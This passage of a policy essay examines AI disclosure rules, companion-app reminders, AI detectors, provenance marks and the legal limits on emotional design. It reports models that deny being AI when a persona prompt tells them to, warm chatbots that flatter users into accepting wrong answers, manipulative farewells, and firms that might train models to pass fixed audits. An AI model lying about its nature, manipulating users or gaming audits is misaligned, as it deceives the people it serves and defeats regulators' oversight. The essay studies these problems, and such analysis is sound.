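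On this reading, the clearer it is that an app offers AI companions, the weaker its duty to say so, even though users may form their strongest attachments on such apps. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users from AI Companions* raises this objection to both existing and proposed laws. An operator in California could argue that no reasonable adult who chose an AI companion would mistake it for a person.

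The EU has partly closed this gap. Providers can't use the exception if children or other vulnerable people may use the system and would find the AI less obvious. Consumer law may also require a companion app to disclose its use of AI before a customer signs up, even if that use is obvious. These protections matter because even if 95% of an app's million users understand that it is an AI, a standard based on the average person can overlook the other 50,000.

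California could have avoided the problem with an earlier version of SB 243, which would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments limited the opening notice to cases where users could be misled and dropped the reminders for users not known to be minors. Together with other changes, these amendments led some of the bill's supporters to withdraw their support.

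### What can a label achieve?

A label is best at preventing deception about whether a person or an AI is writing. Someone who reads and believes it no longer has to guess from the wording, which people do badly. But readers have to notice and remember the label, and nearly a third of participants in Festor and colleagues' first experiment did not. Companies often print real notices in small type below the chat, where they can be even easier to miss, and fraudsters won't include them at all.

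Preventing overtrust is harder, but the AI Act's drafters hoped disclosure would help. It might if people trust a chatbot because they think it is human, though the two experiments on conspiracy beliefs had conflicting results on whether a human label makes a chatbot more persuasive. But the people who accepted more wrong answers from Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot already knew it was an AI. Users can't learn from an AI label how often a chatbot is wrong, or whether its developer trained it to agree with people.

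A more specific message might do better. Allison Chen (2025) concludes from several studies that messages about what language models are may shape people's beliefs about the models and how much they rely on the models' answers. For a warm chatbot, a notice such as "this system may agree with you even when you are wrong" would at least address the mistake of taking its agreement as a sign of being right, but people might stop heeding the notice after seeing it many times.

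Labels are least useful against dependence, because most users of companion apps don't hold a false belief that a label could correct. Lawmakers who want to reduce dependence by repeating the label must therefore assume that repetition works in some other way.

### Do repeated reminders help?

There is a reasonable case for reminders. Beliefs about whether an AI is conscious can gradually change with use, as they did in the British trial. Young children may need to hear more than once that nobody is inside the phone. The interruption could also give people a natural point to stop, regardless of the reminder's content.

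In an opinion paper published in February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people that they're talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or even harmful. They reason that people who become attached to chatbots generally know that they aren't human, and that some confide in a chatbot because, unlike a person, it won't judge them or gossip. Confiding in someone makes people feel closer, they say, so a reminder might encourage the attachment it is supposed to prevent (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*).

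They also expect reminders to hurt some users. People can take comfort from a companion chatbot while feeling sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". An isolated person might feel more alone after a reminder that their only confidant isn't real. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the worst case, someone might want to leave this world to join the chatbot in its own. A young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their final message.

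There is good support for the argument that people already know, but less for the prediction that reminders would deepen attachment. Even if people confide in chatbots because they aren't human, it doesn't follow that reminding them of this would make them confide more. In the closeness experiment, students wrote slightly less to partners labelled as AI and felt less close to them. These were first meetings, though, and the label may have a different effect after a year of daily conversation. The risk of suicide is too serious to dismiss, but one final message isn't enough to show that a reminder would have made matters worse.

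Because the reminders appear only after three hours of continuous use, they would also mostly reach the heaviest users. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged at most about 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT, so they would rarely, if ever, have seen one. The heaviest users may have the most to gain from a break, but they may also be the isolated people whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

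There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure rules work. *CompanionSim* (2026) used synthetic data on conversations with AI companions and found that the companion's disclaimers about being an AI were associated with lower ratings of likability and trust. Likability ratings were higher when users expressed feelings, and this association was about as strong as the one between disclaimers and lower likability. But a companion that people like less may be less addictive or just less comforting, and associations in synthetic data can't show which.

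A proper test would randomly assign regular companion users to receive no reminders, reminders that the companion is an AI, or suggestions to take a break that don't mention AI. It would then track their mood, companion use and contact with other people for several months. It should also vary the timing, since Laestadius wants to know when reminders should pause. A notice that is harmless during a conversation about a film may do harm when a user is confessing despair. It may well be better to direct a distressed user to help first and give the reminder later.

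### Asking the AI directly

If people can't identify an AI by its style, they could ask whether it is one. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that every conversational system should admit to being an AI when a user asks directly. They distinguish a system's identity from the role it plays, so a companion could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but would have to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. Users who enjoy the fiction could keep it and still check whether they are talking to an AI.

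Researchers tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 20 ways of asking whether they were AI and 35 sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times. When set up as plain assistants, most models almost always said they were AI. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to under 50% for most of them. When the models were instructed never to say they were AI, the rate in text fell below 1.5% for every model.

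These rates determine how much a user can learn from an answer. Suppose a user thinks their partner is equally likely to be a person or an AI, and suppose people always truthfully say they are human. The table shows the probability that the partner is an AI if it doesn't admit to being one.

| How often the AI admits it | Chance that a partner who doesn't is an AI |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% |
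| 1.5% | 50% |

The question works well with an honest assistant and is useless against a system whose operator has told it to lie.

Gausen and colleagues argue that building disclosure into the model's behaviour protects users even when an operator leaves out the label. For now, a single sentence of instructions can remove that protection. When other instructions told models to hide that they were AI, they disclosed it less than 25% of the time, even with the added instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked". The tests covered only single questions in English, and newer models may behave differently. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to treat honesty about being an AI as a fixed limit that a persona can't override, or adding a filter that catches false answers. But anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and someone who hears a cloned voice that sounds like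 their frightened daughter is unlikely to ask whether it is an AI.

### Letting software judge

Software can also look for signs that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* uses pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, one between two humans and one between a human and an AI. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked the all-human conversation 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the people who had held the conversations.

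The detectors failed in different ways. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and its accuracy fell to 59% when the machine was ELIZA, which doesn't write like one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time, but when the AI played a character, Claude's accuracy dropped from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%. Combining the two approaches might cover both weaknesses, but the study didn't test this. The best detectors were also newer than the AI systems in the conversations and may have seen similar text in training.

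On single conversations, which are what people usually have to judge, GPTZero was right only 77% of the time. If it misjudges humans and AIs at the same rate, and 5% of someone's correspondents are AI, only 15% of the correspondents it flags will be AI. A flag might justify a follow-up question, but not accusing a friend. Using such a detector can also mean handing private conversations to another company.

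### Marks on content and proof of a person

Provenance marks record where material came from. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the text, picture or sound itself, while signed metadata is attached to the file. The EU's marking rule relies on such methods because software can read a mark even when people notice nothing unusual.

Marks can get lost when someone compresses, converts or edits a file, and retyping a message removes its metadata. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a person made something. Users also need to know that a checking tool exists and how to interpret its result. Gausen and colleagues add that detecting marks in live speech remains difficult, so a check may come after the call has ended. Even when a mark is found, the sender may still have cared enough to spend an hour choosing and correcting the words.

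Proof of personhood instead lets people show that they are human. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already registered, then provides a digital credential that need not reveal the holder's name. This could limit large networks of fake accounts, but it proves only that a person holds the credential. The holder can sell it, lend it to a bot or use it to post condolences written by a chatbot. If websites required credentials everywhere, people without them would lose access, and a badly designed scheme could let companies track those who have them.

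The Commission suggests a related approach for AI agents, which could carry verifiable electronic credentials stating what they are and whom they act for. These would help people deal with honest agents, but a fraudulent agent would pretend to be a person without a credential. The lack of a credential can arouse suspicion only once nearly everyone else has one.

### Why honesty can cost a company money

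The label penalty gives companies a reason not to disclose that they use AI. In the closeness experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, a truthful label removed most or all of the AI's lead over people. A dating or support service that wants customers to feel close to whoever answers them could therefore gain by hiding its AI, while a competitor that disclosed its AI would look worse even if it sent the same messages.

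Suppose, with invented figures, that honest labelling would cost a company €2 million a year in lost business and that the fine for hiding its AI is €15 million. The company would expect to save money by hiding the AI if the yearly chance of getting caught is below about 13%. Customers who can't detect the AI will do little to raise that chance. Regulators can raise it by signing up as customers, checking for the notice and asking the chatbot whether it is human, and former employees may report what they know. Such enforcement can work against established companies, but not against anonymous scammers abroad.

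A disclosure rule that covers every competitor also helps honest companies, because they no longer lose customers to rivals by disclosing. Companion apps lose less by disclosing, because their customers already expect an AI. But a company can also offset the loss from disclosing by making its AI warmer or more flattering. Disclosure alone doesn't prevent this and could even encourage it.

### Could the law limit emotional design?

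Some legislators have tried to restrict what companions do as well as what they disclose. Washington's law limits "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists examples such as imitating a romantic partnership and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving users of any age rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the companion more.

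Such limits address dependence more directly than a label does. In the farewell experiment, changing a single reply kept people chatting longer. Flourish did not use such replies, so an app can offer support without them.

The main objection to a broad ban is that it could remove useful products. California's vetoed AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in specified ways. Newsday reports that the bill targeted systems that simulate a humanlike relationship by retaining personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions, and that it set penalties of $25,000 per violation. The technology industry argued that the bill would take away tools such as AI tutors. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that it was too broad. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he feared it could amount to banning children from using conversational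 bots.

The objection is stronger against rules on tone than against rules on specific conduct. Asking how someone feels can be manipulation or ordinary kindness, and a colder AI companion might give less comfort to a lonely person. A regulator could check specific conduct by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells, but would need to vary the script because companies might train their models to pass a fixed test.

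Another weakness of rules that protect only minors is that they depend on knowing who is a minor. If an operator's duties begin only when it knows a user's age, it has little reason to find out. Mandatory age checks would solve this, but everyone would have to give up some privacy. The farewell experiment showed that adults can also be vulnerable to these tactics. But many adults choose a companion for its affection, and a law limiting that affection would have to justify overriding their choice. A ban on guilt-inducing farewells is easier to defend, because users could keep the affection and leave more easily.
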